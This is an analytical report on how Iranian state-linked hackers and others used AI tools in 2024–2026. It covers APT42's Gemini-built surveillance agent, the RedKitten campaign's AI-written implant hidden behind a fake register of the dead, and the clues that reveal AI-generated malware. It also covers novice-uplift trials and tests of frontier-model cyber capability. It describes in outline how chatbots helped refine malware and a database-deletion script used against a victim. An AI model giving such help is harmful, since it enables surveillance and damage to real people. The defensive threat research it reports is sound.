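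Google also caught APT42, another group that works for the Iranian government, trying to build a "Data Processing Agent". The tool would turn questions in ordinary language into database queries about people's personal data. APT42 wanted it to link phone numbers to their owners, track a person's travel and list people who shared certain attributes. Google disabled the accounts and did not say whether the tool worked.

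Databases have been able to answer such questions for decades, but the tool is attractive because it could let intelligence officers ask them without knowing how to write a query. That might matter more to a surveillance state than help with malware, because spyware and scrapers collect far more contacts, locations and follower lists than a few trained analysts can search.

By the end of 2025, APT42 was using Gemini for the same kinds of work STORM-0817 had done with ChatGPT, and for other tasks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, lists translation, research on targets, debugging and code generation. APT42 also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to respond. Google said this use of Gemini sped up APT42's development of malicious tools, but it gave no measurement. Google had not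 yet seen any government-backed group achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI.

### RedKitten

RedKitten, a campaign that came to light in January 2026, is the closest parallel to STORM-0817. A developer of modest skill apparently used AI to build malware for spying on people who document the Iranian government's abuses, and there is no public evidence of a real victim.

Protests spread across Iran in late December 2025, and the authorities responded with killings, mass arrests and internet blackouts. On 23 January 2026, someone in the Netherlands uploaded an archive called "Tehran Forensic Medical Files" to an online virus-scanning service. HarfangLab's *RedKitten* (2026) describes the five Excel files inside, which were made to look like parts of a list of people who had died in Tehran between 22 December and 20 January.

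Each file contained the same supposedly confidential register of 200 bodies. Separate sheets listed the victims' identities, graphic autopsy notes, laboratory results and the relatives who had collected the bodies. HarfangLab, a cybersecurity company, concluded that the attackers had made up the register. Ages did not match birth dates, and a few doctors had supposedly done an implausible amount of work in a short time. The register omitted the families' addresses but gave unnatural detail about which security agencies were involved.

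A final sheet had instructions to click "Enable Content", which let code hidden in the file run. People searching for missing relatives and human rights groups counting the dead would have had a strong reason to click.

The hidden code installed SloppyMIO, a Windows implant (malware that stays on a computer and waits for commands). SloppyMIO could run commands, steal or add files, and start programs. It downloaded these functions as separate modules from Google Drive and communicated with its operators through Telegram. It read its settings from an AI-generated picture of kittens, probably a joke about the security industry's habit of giving Iranian groups names that end in "Kitten". The developer had hidden the settings in the last binary digit of the pixels' colour values, where changes are too small to see.

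The signs of AI were mostly in the comments, the notes programmers leave to explain code. One in the Excel files read "PART 5: Report the result and schedule if successful". Another, in a file the developer had posted on GitHub, described a script as "ULTRA-RELIABLE & STEALTHY" and called it the "Final Production Version". The second comment reads like unedited chatbot output. HarfangLab judged that AI had very likely written at least part of the Excel code.

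Some comments were in Persian, and one of the operators' Telegram accounts was set to Persian. HarfangLab attributed the campaign with medium confidence to a Persian-speaking actor aligned with the Iranian state. It could not identify the group, although the method of loading the implant resembled one used by a group aligned with the IRGC.

HarfangLab also thought that AI had helped the developer build the campaign rapidly, but the GitHub history begins on 4 October 2025, more than two months before the protests, and records 76 changes up to 23 January. The attackers produced the forged lists quickly, but the developer had been working on the implant for months. Nobody knows how long the developer would have needed without AI.

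HarfangLab then monitored the Telegram bots that controlled the implant. The only infected machines it saw connecting were sandboxes, isolated test computers on which analysts run suspicious files. On 26 January the operators sent 13 commands to three machines, requesting details such as the running programs and the computer's make and model, possibly to find out whether they had infected a real person's computer. HarfangLab could have missed victims who connected before it started watching.

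HarfangLab concluded that AI had probably enabled the developer to add the modules and the hidden settings, but could not make up for hasty assembly and a "lack of deep technical understanding". For example, the Excel code left a log file on the victim's desktop, and the implant seemed designed for ten modules but could download only five.

### Emojis and tidy code

OpenAI saw STORM-0817's requests to ChatGPT but released no sample of the malware, whereas HarfangLab had RedKitten's malware and had to infer the requests from it. Two reports on more established Iranian groups rely on the same kind of inference.

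Group-IB, another security company, first saw MuddyWater's Operation Olalampo, a phishing campaign aimed mainly at the Middle East and North Africa, on 26 January 2026. One of its programs, CHAR, let the attackers control a computer remotely through Telegram and contained four debugging messages with emojis. Group-IB thinks an AI model wrote parts of the code and MuddyWater forgot to clean up the messages. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found MuddyWater using AI-generated code to develop tools quickly.

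Check Point Research's *Fast and Furious* (2026) covers Nimbus Manticore, an IRGC-affiliated group that it ranks among the most sophisticated in Iran. During the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026, the group replaced its usual backdoor with a new one, MiniFast, and kept modifying it. Check Point thinks AI helped the group work quickly. But it also says wartime demands sped up development, and programmers this skilled could probably have written MiniFast without AI.

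Chatbots often write code in the style of a tutorial, with cheerful messages and a note for each step. People sometimes do the same, so none of these signs proves that a chatbot wrote the code.

| Sign | Malware | How it could appear without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis in debugging messages | CHAR | The programmer likes emojis, or copied the code from someone who does |
| Numbered steps in comments | SloppyMIO | The programmer learned from tutorials |
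| Elaborate error handling for simple operations | MiniFast | The programmer is cautious or follows a team's rules |
| Long, descriptive names for functions | MiniFast | Programming courses recommend them |

The rarer emojis are in malware that people write unaided, the more strongly an emoji suggests AI use. If, to use invented figures, emojis appeared in 20% of AI-assisted malware and 2% of the rest, finding one would multiply the odds of AI use by ten and raise an analyst's estimate from 50% to about 91%. Group-IB says only that emojis are rare in human-written code. Google had already seen MuddyWater using Gemini to develop malware, however, which strengthens Group-IB's case.

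Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes a criminal group's attack script that included a made-up severity score for the flaw it exploited. People seldom make that mistake, so it is better evidence of AI use than style is. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used AI.

Even a correct inference shows little about how much AI helped the operator. Four emojis could mean that a chatbot wrote a few lines or most of a program. An operator can also delete them in a minute, so malware with no such traces may still have been made with a lot of help from AI.

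### Faster, but not new

In July, Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) reviewed many of these cases, along with STORM-0817's, and judged that AI had very likely sped up Iran's existing methods without creating new ones. Iranian hackers still relied on phishing, stolen passwords, data-wiping malware and leaks of stolen files. Recorded Future thought Iran had gained most from AI in propaganda, where it could produce videos and posts much faster.

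This conclusion is based on the same cases that support it, so the review is not independent confirmation. Recorded Future also acknowledged that Iran's internet blackouts had left large gaps in what outsiders could see.

The conclusion applies to Iran as a whole. Iranian groups had modular malware long before RedKitten, so its developer added nothing to the country's abilities. But AI may still have allowed that developer to do something for the first time. Recorded Future itself wrote that AI reduces the expertise needed to attack industrial equipment. If more people can carry out existing kinds of attacks, Iran can launch more of them without developing new ones.

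A small amount of help can also contribute to real damage. Recorded Future cites a report that Ababil of Minab, a hacking persona probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry, used ChatGPT to refine a script for listing and deleting databases. STORM-0817 had asked for similar help, but Ababil of Minab used its script against a victim, the American vehicle-tracking service Vyncs, in April 2026.

Google's May report describes a shift to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers, but its main examples of AI-assisted searches for software flaws came from groups linked to China and North Korea. One North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found that attackers, like other users, still mostly used AI for research and troubleshooting, as STORM-0817 did in 2024.

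The example most relevant to phone spyware is PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that Google did not link to Iran. Unlike STORM-0817's malware, which was debugged with AI, PROMPTSPY needs AI while it runs. It sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using AI agents designed for legitimate security testing. The agency said the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new and that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". But the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, and ordinary security practices would have stopped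 nearly all the attacks.

The warning was not specifically about Iran. Despite the word "alarming", it was similar to Recorded Future's conclusion, since both were that attackers were using old methods faster. That speed still puts at risk anyone who was safe only because attackers lacked the time to target them.

### Do weaker hackers gain the most?

The RAND trial described earlier is the most direct test of whether AI helps less skilled attackers. Aguirre and colleagues used leading 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Novices appeared to gain more from AI than technical participants did on the easiest attack, though chance could explain the result. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

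Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. The researchers suggest that AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them throughout. HarfangLab similarly described a developer who got further with AI but could not put the parts together well. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups.

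By contrast, in a contest run by the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box, experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled ones had weaker results. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, on 36 challenges over three days. This was not a randomised trial, so the teams with AI may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores. The evidence is weaker than RAND's, but it is a reason not to assume that beginners always gain the most.

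Newer agents may make the question less important. When Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code in 2026, the person in charge had little to do except deal with frozen processes. The earlier human participants had eight hours and a chatbot. No defenders were trying to detect the attack, so the test probably overstates what a novice could do to a well-guarded network.

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings have changed just as quickly since it rated GPT-4o "low" in 2024. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical". With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's definition, a model could also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended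 targets when given only a general goal.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK institute AISI, describes tests of the models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), just after saying that attackers' tools offered nothing new. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about attacks that had already happened.

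Debugging an app that uploads contact lists is much easier than breaking into such a network, so the skill of the best models would no longer limit a developer like STORM-0817's. Access might be a limit, because the public versions have the cyber safeguards that AISI switched off for its tests. But the NCSC found attackers using cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models.
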